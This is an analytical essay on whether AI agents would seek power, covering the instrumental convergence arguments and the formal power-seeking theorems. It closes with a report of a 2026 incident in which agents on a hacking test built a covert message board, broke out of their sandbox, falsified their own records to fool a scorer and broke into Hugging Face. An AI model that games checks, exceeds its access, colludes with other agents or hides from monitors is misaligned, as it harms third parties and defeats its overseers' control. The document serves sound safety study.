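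The people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, spent the next day checking the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib states it, and several independent programs checked the proof itself. The communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof is correct. The machine therefore completed its task, and it did so without destroying the solar system.

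An earlier attempt resembles Minsky's story even more closely. In the summer of 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to try seriously to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that it failed but made progress on a related problem. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line, and Claude improved on what mathematicians could prove about the share that do. Claude was failing at an extremely hard problem, which is when more computing power should have been most attractive, but the attempt ended in a partial result.

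Both episodes count against the boldest version of the argument. In his talk Omohundro expected trouble from "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system", whatever its design. A system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis is powerful by most standards people would have accepted in 2008. Defenders may be right to answer that it still isn't powerful enough, but they should say beforehand how powerful a system has to be. Otherwise no well-behaved system could count as evidence against them.

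The episodes are much weaker evidence about the careful versions of the argument. By the reasoning above, an agent compares the gain from taking control with the chance of getting away with it, and Claude's chance of taking over the world's computers was presumably close to zero. Neither a ruthless system nor a scrupulous one would have tried, so the fact that Claude didn't try doesn't show which kind it is.

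Claude also worked differently from the machine in Minsky's thought experiment, which works alone towards a single goal and has nobody to tell it when to stop. In Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he chose the two ideas to combine and steered the work to the right setting, and Claude went far ahead of him near the end. A much smaller experiment would be a better test of motive. Researchers could give an agent a problem that it can't solve with the machines it has, leave some unapproved machines within easy reach, and see what it does.

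Several people saw the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning, but mostly about AI's abilities. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had said in 2024 that he wouldn't want to meet an AI able to prove it, as Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* Häggström himself fears that systems this good at mathematics will soon be good enough at AI research to improve themselves. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, takes that possibility seriously but also considers the opposite one, that such intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding.

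These disagreements bear more on whether an agent could operate infrastructure than on whether it would have a reason to. They also show how poor a guide forecasts can be. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that somebody would settle the hypothesis in 2035. This is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of any argument that relies on agents being too weak to take control for another decade.

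### How badly misaligned an agent would have to be

An agent can value other things enough to outweigh the attraction of control, so whether it seeks power depends largely on how far those values might go wrong. Thorstad calls the usual reasoning the argument from misalignment, and he finds it in Carlsmith, in Dung, and in Ngo and Bales. Its two premises are that humanity will soon deploy many kinds of misaligned agents and that such agents would probably seek power to a catastrophic degree.

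His objection is that no single meaning of "misaligned" makes both premises plausible. Ngo and Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. Dung counts a model as misaligned if it doesn't pursue the goals its designers want it to have. By either definition, a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned. People will almost certainly deploy systems with faults of that size, so the first premise is plausible. But there is no reason to expect the green-tea system to overthrow anyone, so the second premise fails.

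To save the second premise, a defender must assume severe misalignment, and Thorstad describes two forms this could take. In "catastrophic underweighting", an agent gives far too little weight to some kinds of human disempowerment. In "rapid swamping", an agent values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the disempowerment of humanity. Such an agent might care about people a good deal and still sacrifice them for proofs or green tea. The first premise then needs a new defense, because it is much less obvious that anyone will deploy agents like these.

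Defenders can point to known ways that goals go wrong. One is that developers often can't specify exactly what they want, so they reward something that usually goes along with it. A simulated gardening agent was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. A system meant to stack a red block on a blue one was rewarded for the height of the red block's top, and it learned to stand the red block on end.

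A goal that works well in training can also lead to different behavior in a new situation. One agent learned to open chests with keys in a game where keys were scarce. When it was later given plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where there were many of them. It chopped as fast as it could, and when it moved to new surroundings, it destroyed the forest.

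Thorstad accepts all this but thinks it falls far short of supporting the argument. The agents in these examples were very simple, and none of their mistakes came close to being catastrophic. Language models also understand ordinary morality and ordinary instructions rather well. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best available, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to end suffering and save lives without causing needless harm.

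This is a fair reply to Russell's example. Russell's system follows an instruction with an extreme literalness that people rarely see in current language models. But the conversation shows only that the model can produce the right answer when someone asks it directly. A system can understand what people want without acting on it, so the conversation doesn't show whether an agent would act on that answer many steps into a hard task, with a score at stake.

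A different reply, based on Carlsmith's premises, is that Thorstad asks for too much. The fourth premise is that *some* misaligned systems, not necessarily most, will seek power in high-impact ways. In the 2021 version, many systems together can also cause the loss of human power, so no single agent has to aim at world domination. If companies run hundreds of millions of agents, even a tiny fraction with severe misalignment would be a large number.

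That is a good reply to the demand for a "wide range" of agents, but it makes the fifth premise harder to defend, because a few power-seeking agents would have to defeat both people and all the agents that were still doing what people wanted.

A defender can also adopt Dung's version of the thesis, that certain goals are instrumentally useful for a wide range of final goals and situations. An agent could then be dangerous even with an ordinary goal, such as finishing a research program, if it lacked enough concern for human control to hold it back. This is severe misalignment by Thorstad's definition, but it might arise because developers left out that concern, and an omission is easier to overlook than a terrible goal that they put in. We can't infer from the thesis alone how likely this omission is, because that depends on how developers train the agent.

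Ngo and Bales offer a reason to distrust reassuring evidence. Modern AI systems are complex and hard to interpret, and an agent with misaligned goals may have an incentive to hide them. Thorstad lists this worry among the defenders' reasons, and it applies to his own exchange with GPT-4o, since a deceptive model would have given the same answer.

He responds to the wider worry about goals going wrong by arguing that more capable systems will have experienced many more situations and so, like people with more experience, will misjudge new ones less often. That seems right for honest mistakes such as collecting keys. The argument is weaker for deliberate concealment, which greater capability could make easier.

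The appeal to concealment can also be taken too far. If good behavior is never evidence of good goals, no amount of testing could reassure anyone or refute the argument. In practice, an agent with a strong tendency to seek control would have to hide it consistently, even when taking a little extra access was easy and seemed safe. Frequent misbehavior in such cases would support the defenders' view, while its absence across many varied tests would be evidence against it, though weaker evidence if the agents could tell that they were being tested.

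### Agents that do not maximize

The agent in the calculation above is a maximizer, meaning that it always picks the action with the highest expected value. Omohundro used the expected utility theorem from economics to argue that advanced systems would come to behave this way. He explained that any agent that doesn't act as if it were maximizing some measure of value can be exploited, meaning that it can lose resources and get nothing it values in return.

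Omohundro's example is a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person could keep buying tickets and travel in circles forever. Markets and evolution select against weaknesses like this only when a competitor exploits them. But Omohundro expected a self-improving system to look for all its possible weaknesses and remove them wherever that took few enough resources.

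Thorstad notes that many arguments for Goal Pursuit depend on this picture of agents, and he cites a 2025 paper by Adam Bales, *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, for doubts about it. The reasoning could fail in at least two ways. A traveler with circular preferences can avoid ruin by refusing to buy a third ticket, without making the preferences consistent. And even an agent that does maximize something need not maximize anything that power would help with. It could value doing nothing above everything else and still satisfy the theorem.

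An agent can have a motive to seek control without being a strict maximizer. People save money for a house without maximizing anything, because they want the house and can see that money helps. Similarly, an agent that usually takes steps that help with its task has a reason to seek more access when it can tell that access would help. Developers also train agents to succeed at long tasks, which favors agents that find ways around obstacles.

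The objection does weaken the step from some control to unlimited control. An agent that stops when its prospects are good enough might settle for a 0.90 chance of achieving its goal and leave the extra machines alone, even if it were certain to get them. It wouldn't turn the solar system into computers to raise that chance from 0.99 to 0.999. But it would not settle for a chance of 0.10, and it might then use the forgotten password as readily as a maximizer would.

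### The timing problem

Omohundro also expected agents to resist changes to their goals, because such changes would make the original goals harder to achieve. If an arsonist persuaded an agent that loved books to burn them, for instance, the agent would from then on work against everything it had aimed at before. He allowed for a few odd exceptions, such as an agent that deletes part of its goal to save storage space, or one that gives itself a desire for revenge and lets others know about it to deter attacks.

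Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that this is a mistake. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality, since it is supposed to hold whatever an agent's ends are.

Suppose the agent loves books on Monday and abandons that goal on Tuesday. From Tuesday on it doesn't have the goal, so it can't be failing to take the means to it. The change itself is therefore not a failure of means-rationality. Abandoning books might be a poor choice of ends, but the thesis doesn't cover the choice of ends.

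One reply starts from the agent's position on Monday, before its goal is changed. Suppose its goal is that people will still be reading books in ten years, and it learns that an engineer plans to change that goal overnight. The agent's own work over those ten years is one means to the goal, so if it lets the engineer go ahead, it gives up that means while it still has the goal. People reason this way about themselves too. For example, someone who has decided to stop smoking may throw out her cigarettes tonight because she expects to feel differently tomorrow.

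The reply works only for changes that the agent foresees and for goals that concern the future. An agent can't act to prevent a drift in its goals that it doesn't notice. And if an agent's goal is only to do whatever its owners currently ask, new instructions don't change that goal.

The dispute matters most for lasting control, because retraining is one way a system's owners can correct it. If Southan, Ward and Semler are right, an agent has less reason to resist retraining than Omohundro supposed. It would still have reason to gather resources, since a chess robot whose goal may change tomorrow still plays better today with more computers.

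## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Claims about what "most" agents would do depend on how people count agents or goals. The power-seeking theorems use one precise way of counting. Their critics accept the mathematics but dispute whether the count is evidence about the agents that companies train.

### Markov decision processes

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them. The model has states, each a full description of the situation at one moment, and actions. In Pac-Man, a state is everything on the screen and an action is a push of the joystick. The next state depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps chance, so it makes no difference how the player reached the current state.

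A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The discount rate, *γ* (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much future rewards count. If *γ* is 0.5, a reward one step away counts half as much as a reward now, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy earns a higher discounted total reward.

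The model is highly simplified. It has a finite number of states, the agent always knows which one it is in, and the original theorems assume the agent acts optimally. Other people appear only as part of the rules for how one state leads to the next, like the ghosts in Pac-Man.

### A definition of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Their definition is

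POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *s* is the state, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* under the reward function *R*. *V*(*s*, *γ*) is the highest total discounted reward an agent starting in *s* could earn under *R*. E means the average over reward functions drawn from some distribution, for example one that gives every state a random reward between 0 and 1. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't influence. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step, because the total would otherwise grow without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

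Suppose the agent is in a state it can never leave, such as being switched off, where the reward is 0.5 at each step and *γ* is 0.9. The total is 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. Subtracting the reward for the starting state leaves 4.5, and multiplying by 0.1 / 0.9 gives back the reward of 0.5. Random rewards between 0 and 1 average 0.5, so being switched off has a power of 0.5.

Now take a state from which the agent can move to any of three permanent end states. It will choose the best of three random rewards, which averages 3/4. For *n* end states the average is *n* / (*n* + 1), so power approaches 1 as *n* grows. The definition doesn't refer to other people, so it measures general power, not power over people.

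### The two theorems

The first theorem is that states with more options have more power for most reward functions. Both "more options" and "most" have exact meanings. Every policy produces a pattern of visits to later states. One state has at least as many options as another if its patterns include a copy of the other's after relabeling some states. In this sense, a hotel with ten free rooms contains a copy of a hotel with three free rooms.

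The definition of "most" starts with any reward function, or any distribution of them, and every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. The state with more options must have more power in at least as many of these shuffled versions as the other state does. Turner and colleagues prove this by pairing the versions. If the state with fewer options has more power in some version, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives a version in which the state with more options has more power. Each version of the first kind is paired with a different version of the second kind, so the first kind can never outnumber the second.

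The second theorem connects options to behavior. Suppose two actions lead into separate parts of the environment that the agent can't reach in any other way, and one part contains a copy of the other. Then for most reward functions, in the same sense of "most", the action that keeps more options open is at least as likely to be optimal. The parts have to be separate because an agent that could return from the smaller one would lose nothing by trying it first.

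A related result covers agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time. For most reward functions, such an agent won't settle in a particular state if it could settle in several others instead. Researchers usually model shutdown as a single state with no exit, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, touching a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities. Staying alive is therefore better under most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score.

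The move most likely to be optimal can give less power than another move, so it isn't true by definition that optimal agents seek power. In one example from Turner and colleagues, going north keeps three end states within reach, and going northeast keeps only two of those three. North gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but northeast is optimal with probability 2/3, because north is a detour on the way to the two end states that both moves can reach.

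### Counting the orderings

A small example shows what the count establishes and what it leaves open. Suppose one action leads an agent to a single end state, A, where it is switched off. A second action lets it choose among three end states, B, C and D. The agent cares only about where it ends up, and each of the four end states has a different reward.

Four rewards can be ranked in 24 ways. A comes first in 6, and B, C or D comes first in the other 18. If every ordering counts equally, the second action leads to the best end state in 18 of 24 cases, or 3 in 4. The pairing argument gives the same answer, because swapping A with B, with C or with D turns each ordering that has A first into three different orderings that favor the second action.

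Now suppose engineers train the agent to stop when told to, and this makes each ordering with A on top nine times as likely as each of the others. The 6 orderings that favor shutdown have a combined weight of 54, and the other 18 have a combined weight of 18. Shutdown is now best with a probability of 54/72, which is also 3 in 4. The agent has the same options as before and the theorem is still true, but the prediction has reversed because the weights changed.

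More generally, if there are *n* end states behind the second action and each ordering with A on top is *w* times as likely as each of the others, the probability that shutdown is best is *w* / (*w* + *n*). With 999 other end states, *w* would have to be more than 999 for shutdown to be the more likely choice. But training may not work on orderings one at a time, so having many options doesn't necessarily make it hopeless. If training gives an agent a general disposition to stop when told, and that disposition holds in 75% of cases, adding more end states needn't lower the 75%.

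Turner and colleagues note in a footnote that "most" counts every shuffled version of a reward function equally, though some versions may be more likely in practice. They also caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power. They think designers may find it hard to specify a reward function that avoids the problem, but that is a claim about which reward functions are likely in practice, and it needs separate evidence.

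### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad distinguishes the weak claim that power is useful from the strong claim that agents would pursue it catastrophically, and he thinks the theorems don't establish the strong claim. One of his objections, which he calls premise shifting, is that the theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. If they apply to real agents, they help explain why people might be unable to stop an agent already trying to take over, but they don't show that any agent would try.

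To fill this gap, Turner and colleagues conjecture that an agent tends to gather resources at the expense of others if it cares enough about the future. They say that they don't yet understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower anyone else. Power in their sense is also compatible with any goal. Thorstad points out that an agent seeking it could be putting itself in the best position to save the whales.

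This is a good objection to using the theorems as an argument for catastrophe. The claim about motive is weaker, so it needs less support. An agent with a reason to avoid shutdown has some reason to care who controls the electricity and cooling for its machines. But it could also avoid shutdown by copying itself elsewhere, or by doing its job so well that nobody wants to switch it off. We can't infer from the theorems which option it would choose, so even a strong motive to stay on is only weak evidence of a motive to take over a data center.

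In one of his objections, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. It can do only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so by the second theorem most reward functions favor going in. If ten Dreamland states replaced A in the example above, the best end state would be in Dreamland in 10 of 13 cases.

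Defenders could accept that conclusion, but then the threat would have an easy technical fix. They could instead answer that any sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but accepting it means giving up the original argument. If a thousand ways of counting sheep are worth no more than one, we can't conclude much from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

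Dreamland would probably fail as a safety proposal, because an agent whose goal is to prove theorems has no use for sheep, however many ways there are to count them. The example is more useful as a test of the counting method, because it shows that the result depends on how finely a modeler divides the world into states. Counting every possible breaker setting in an electricity grid as a separate state gives an astronomical number of options, but an agent that only needs power for its own building may not care about any of the differences between them.

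Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on its actual rewards, and shuffled ones have no influence on it. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down, even though most ways of shuffling those numbers would favor staying on. He compares this to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If blackmail and murder are also options, a crime ranks first in three quarters of the shuffled orderings, but that makes him no more likely to commit one.

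The theorems would therefore matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with the shuffled values. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that we want to know what will happen given designers' likely choices. Results that ignore those choices show at most that designers should use some judgment.

I think this is right about the theorems taken alone, but it doesn't follow that the real weights are favorable. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to see that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. But whether it would act on that insight depends on its training.

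### What changes when an agent has been trained

Training can shape an agent's behavior only in situations that come up during training, or ones the agent treats as similar. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) use this point to reply to the objection about inertness. They define the training-compatible goal set as the set of goals for which the agent's behavior in training would be optimal. Two goals in this set can be identical across everything the agent met in training and still differ completely elsewhere.

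Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so going for the coin and going to the end earned the same rewards. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. None of the states it can reach from there appeared in training, so their rewards can be shuffled without affecting how well the agent's goal fits the training. Suppose the agent can keep returning to *n* of these states, and cares enough about the future that repeated visits count for more than a single one. If shutdown is optimal under some goal, swapping shutdown's reward with that of any of the *n* states makes carrying on optimal. The agent therefore avoids shutdown for at least *n* out of every *n* + 1 goals, which is again 3 in 4 when there are three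 such states.

This is an improvement because it counts only goals that training could have produced, but it relies on strong assumptions, most of which the paper lists. The agent must learn a goal, and training must pick that goal at random from the compatible set. Rewards can't be negative, so continuing is never worse than shutting down. This excludes an agent that dislikes every extra hour of work and so has a reason to shut down.

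Random selection is the hardest assumption to accept, and CoinRun is evidence against it. If the agent's rewards in the new levels had been random, it would most likely have done something unrelated to coins or the end of the level. Instead it did something closely related to what had earned it rewards before. The theorem can't be used to predict which habits an agent will carry over from training to a new task. An agent that has stopped on request in thousands of varied tasks may also stop on request in a new one, but an agent that has earned its rewards by getting around obstacles may treat the request as another obstacle.

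Training could even shift the weights towards power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how an agent with misaligned goals might behave well during training because it expects supervisors to penalize anything else. The good behavior would earn high rewards, which would reinforce the misaligned goals behind it. The agent would already need to have such goals and understand its situation well enough to hide them, so the paper describes a possible mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

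Turner has since become a severe critic of how people use his results. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal explanation of the theorems, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects that the post gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. In training, the reward is used to adjust the agent's network, and the agent need not end up pursuing the reward.

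Turner recommends his later work with Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, as more realistic. It drops the assumption that agents are optimal and considers ways of making decisions that range from perfect to random. The result depends on whether a decision-making process is retargetable, meaning that a change in its rewards or other settings would redirect its choices. A program that always takes the first option on a list isn't retargetable, but most useful agents are to some degree. This deals with the objection that real agents make mistakes, but one still has to know how likely training is to produce each setting.

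### Gallow's weaker biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what follows if we assume that an agent's desires are random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and looks for choices that she would make more often than chance. If she has ten options, chance is 10%, so choosing one of them 11% of the time counts as a bias in his sense, even though she would probably choose something else.

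Gallow finds three biases. Sia tends towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, or give her more options later. A simple case illustrates the reason for the first. If she can have one outcome for certain, another for certain, or a coin flip between them, the coin flip is never better than both of the others. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or gathering resources.

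Gallow denies that the bias towards having more choices later amounts to seeking power in any ordinary sense, though it may look like the result that Turner and colleagues proved. More options take longer to choose from, and having more options than others can cause resentment. Extra means also don't help with some goals. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would only delay the delivery.

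People sometimes reply that gaining power would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about Sia's desires. He is right about drawbacks such as delay or broken friendships. But greater ability could make an attempt to gain power more likely to succeed whatever Sia wants, so the reply has some merit.

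*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the problem of random desires. It argues from premises about an agent's persistence that the agent has an incentive to escape human override, whatever its goal. But it concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". Whether an AI system would try to take control of a power grid depends mostly on that size, since a very small incentive wouldn't be worth any risk of discovery.

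### Why options can't always be ranked by power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is more favorable to the thesis. It drops the assumption that agents collect rewards step by step and lets an agent have any preferences over final outcomes. An agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could bring about in the other, and some more. An agent with random preferences is more likely than not to choose the position with more power.

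Survival usually fits this definition. A destroyed agent can't affect anything, and a surviving one can produce roughly the same result by doing nothing, but it can also do other things. If a position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, as extra money or computing time might, a random agent is almost certain to prefer it and would accept at least some small risk to reach it.

But in most real choices, each option makes some things possible and rules out others. Tarsney considers broader definitions that can compare more positions, but he proves that no definition can rank them all and still predict what random agents will choose. Here is his argument with four outcomes.

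Suppose a data center will serve a hospital, a bank, a university or a film studio next year, and an agent can have either a veto or an endorsement in the decision. A veto rules out one customer and leaves the other three with a 1/3 chance each. An endorsement raises one customer's chance to 1/2 and leaves the others with 1/6 each.

| Agent's values | Expected value of a veto | Expected value of an endorsement |
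|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three customers are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one customer is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the veto because it only has to prevent one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent prefers the endorsement. So we need to know something about an agent's goals before we can say which kind of influence gives it more power, in a sense that predicts its choices. This is also true of infrastructure. An agent that wants to make threats would value being able to shut down a grid, but that ability is nearly worthless to an agent that needs the electricity.

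The problem shrinks as power becomes more complete. An agent that could bring about any outcome with near certainty would have the veto, the endorsement and every other kind of power, so nearly any goal would favor that position over a weaker one. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Even then, an agent might not seek power if its prospects were already very good or if seeking power had very serious downsides. He expects the thesis to predict much less in a world where many agents and people hold each other in check.

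He also allows that an agent might dislike seeking power. If we know nothing about an agent, he suggests, it is as likely to dislike power as to be attracted to it, so the general tendency might still hold. But developers do know something about their agents and can try to train them to dislike seeking power.

### From an abstract choice to a power grid

The theorems would need several additions to predict that an agent would take over a grid or a data center, starting with the consequences of a failed attempt. Suppose an agent can either leave a data center's controls alone, which leads to one outcome, or try to seize them, which lets it choose among three other outcomes if it succeeds. Each outcome has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. If the attempt is certain to succeed, trying is the better choice for 3/4 of reward functions.

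Now say that the attempt works with probability *q*, and that failure is worth 0. The agent should try only if *q* times the best of the three rewards is greater than the reward for leaving the controls alone. That reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the share of reward functions that favor trying is

*q* × 3/4.

With *q* at 0.5, the share falls from 3/4 to 3/8, so most reward functions now favor leaving the controls alone. Even with a million outcomes to choose from, the share would rise only to about *q*, so an attempt with a 30% chance of success could never be the better choice for more than about 30% of reward functions.

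But if failure leaves the agent where it started, the share stays at 3/4 for any *q* above zero. The theorem's count therefore applies much better to trying a password the agent has found, where failure may change little, than to attacking a control room. The agent in the model also knows exactly what each action leads to, whereas a real agent may not know whether anyone is watching an account.

The model also leaves out rivals. A grid's operators can change their defenses after one strange event, and other companies' agents may want the same machines. The model can include these rivals only by building their reactions into its fixed rules. One party's influence also doesn't always reduce another's. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who would each go along with whatever any of them suggested, so each has complete power over the toppings. Similarly, an agent gains little by overruling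 a grid's operators if they already grant its reasonable requests for electricity, and gains more if they want something different and won't give way.

In the theorems, an agent's power also includes options it has no idea how to use. Turner and colleagues note that some policy would have the reader pick a winning lottery ticket, but that it would be odd to say the reader has the power to win. They propose a version of their definition based on the best policy the agent knows. By that measure, access to a control room gives little power to an agent that can't tell which breaker feeds which street. Such an agent may do better by keeping a cloud account it understands.

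The advantage of keeping options open also grows with how much the agent cares about the future. An agent that cares only about the next step compares the rewards of the two next states and ignores whatever lies beyond them, so when rewards are random, each action is best equally often. An agent whose task ends on Friday has much less use for lasting control of a substation than one with an open-ended goal.

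The largest addition to the theorems would be the weights that actual training gives to different goals. Researchers can't derive these weights from the number of options an agent has, so they have to observe trained agents.

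## OpenAI's agents and the intrusion into Hugging Face

In a failure at OpenAI in July 2026, agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. More than a thousand transcripts show what the agents did and what they wrote while doing it, an unusually detailed record of trained agents. The case leaves little doubt that redirection occurred, but people who have studied it disagree about the agents' motives.

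### The test

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent must exploit that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag, and submit it as proof. OpenAI's technical report says the company ran the test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access.

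Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

### A package repository becomes a message board

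Agents in the sandbox still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package repository that fetched programs from the internet for them. In early May, during training, one agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried to reach them through Artifactory and failed, but happened to leave a file there. A few days later, another agent that was missing a protein database left a note in Artifactory asking for a copy. Other agents found such notes and added their own.

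The agents could create this first message board without breaking in, because OpenAI had given them a shared credential that could write files to Artifactory. Leaving notes there was repurposing in the full sense, because Artifactory was designed to distribute software and nobody had given the agents permission to use it for notes.

Agents did need a security flaw to reach the internet. By May 26 they had found a way to make Artifactory send requests to outside addresses. This made Artifactory a confused deputy, much like Tymshare's compiler, because it had permission to use the internet and used that permission for agents that had none.

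OpenAI missed several warnings. One of its teams noticed the notes and some forbidden internet use in late May. On June 26 agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 4 the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and made it unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also erased the message board, and resumed testing on July 7. The leaders of the response did not yet understand how much the agents had been communicating.

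By the evening of July 8, agents had internet access and a new message board. OpenAI had trained the internal model during the weeks when the earlier board existed, which may be why its agents replaced that board so quickly.

### The intrusion

The main board began when an agent posted a short message asking for ideas. The agent had concluded that its task was impossible, because the program threw away the output of the faulty code before anything else could use it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages.

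Within hours they had also worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could calculate the correct flag for any task without exploiting anything. But the published paper on ExploitGym led them to believe that the scorer, the program that grades each run, would also read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the check they expected. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that none of this improved their scores.

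Hundreds of agents joined projects to get around the imagined check. Some tried to replace the programs they had to attack with easier ones, and others tried to falsify their own records or learn how the scorer worked. The agents became interested in Hugging Face because they thought it might host records of other runs, which could contain clues about the scorer.

On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset. The next morning the same agent obtained confidential data from one of the company's servers, and by the afternoon agents were running their own commands there. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

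The attack had mostly stopped before Hugging Face locked the agents out. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all the leading coordinators the investigators identified. The investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted monitoring first flagged the attack, and the company then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until July 20.

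### The outside investigation

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

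They found that about 1,200 agents used the main board between July 8 and July 13 and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for some hours when the attack began.

That last figure doesn't describe OpenAI's agents in general, because only a few percent of the tens of thousands the company had launched ever used the board. Many of these had found it because they were stuck on impossible tasks and already looking for a way to cheat.

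The investigators' evidence improved between visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. They suspected that these covered only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI checked and estimated the share at roughly 30%. For the last visit, OpenAI added every transcript that a simple search linked to the board, bringing the total to about 1,300. To test the larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for their authors. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and believe that agents in the set were responsible for six more. They learned only on this visit that some agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own records.

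Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another Sol agent suggested that the first summary might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

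They did not catch Sol lying, but they could not rule it out. That possibility matters more for claims about why an agent joined the attack, which depend heavily on how Sol interpreted what the agent wrote. It matters less for message counts, which need little judgment and could be repeated with ordinary software.

### Why the agents joined

The investigators had Sol examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11, and label every reason they gave, so one agent could have several labels.

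| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| A broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
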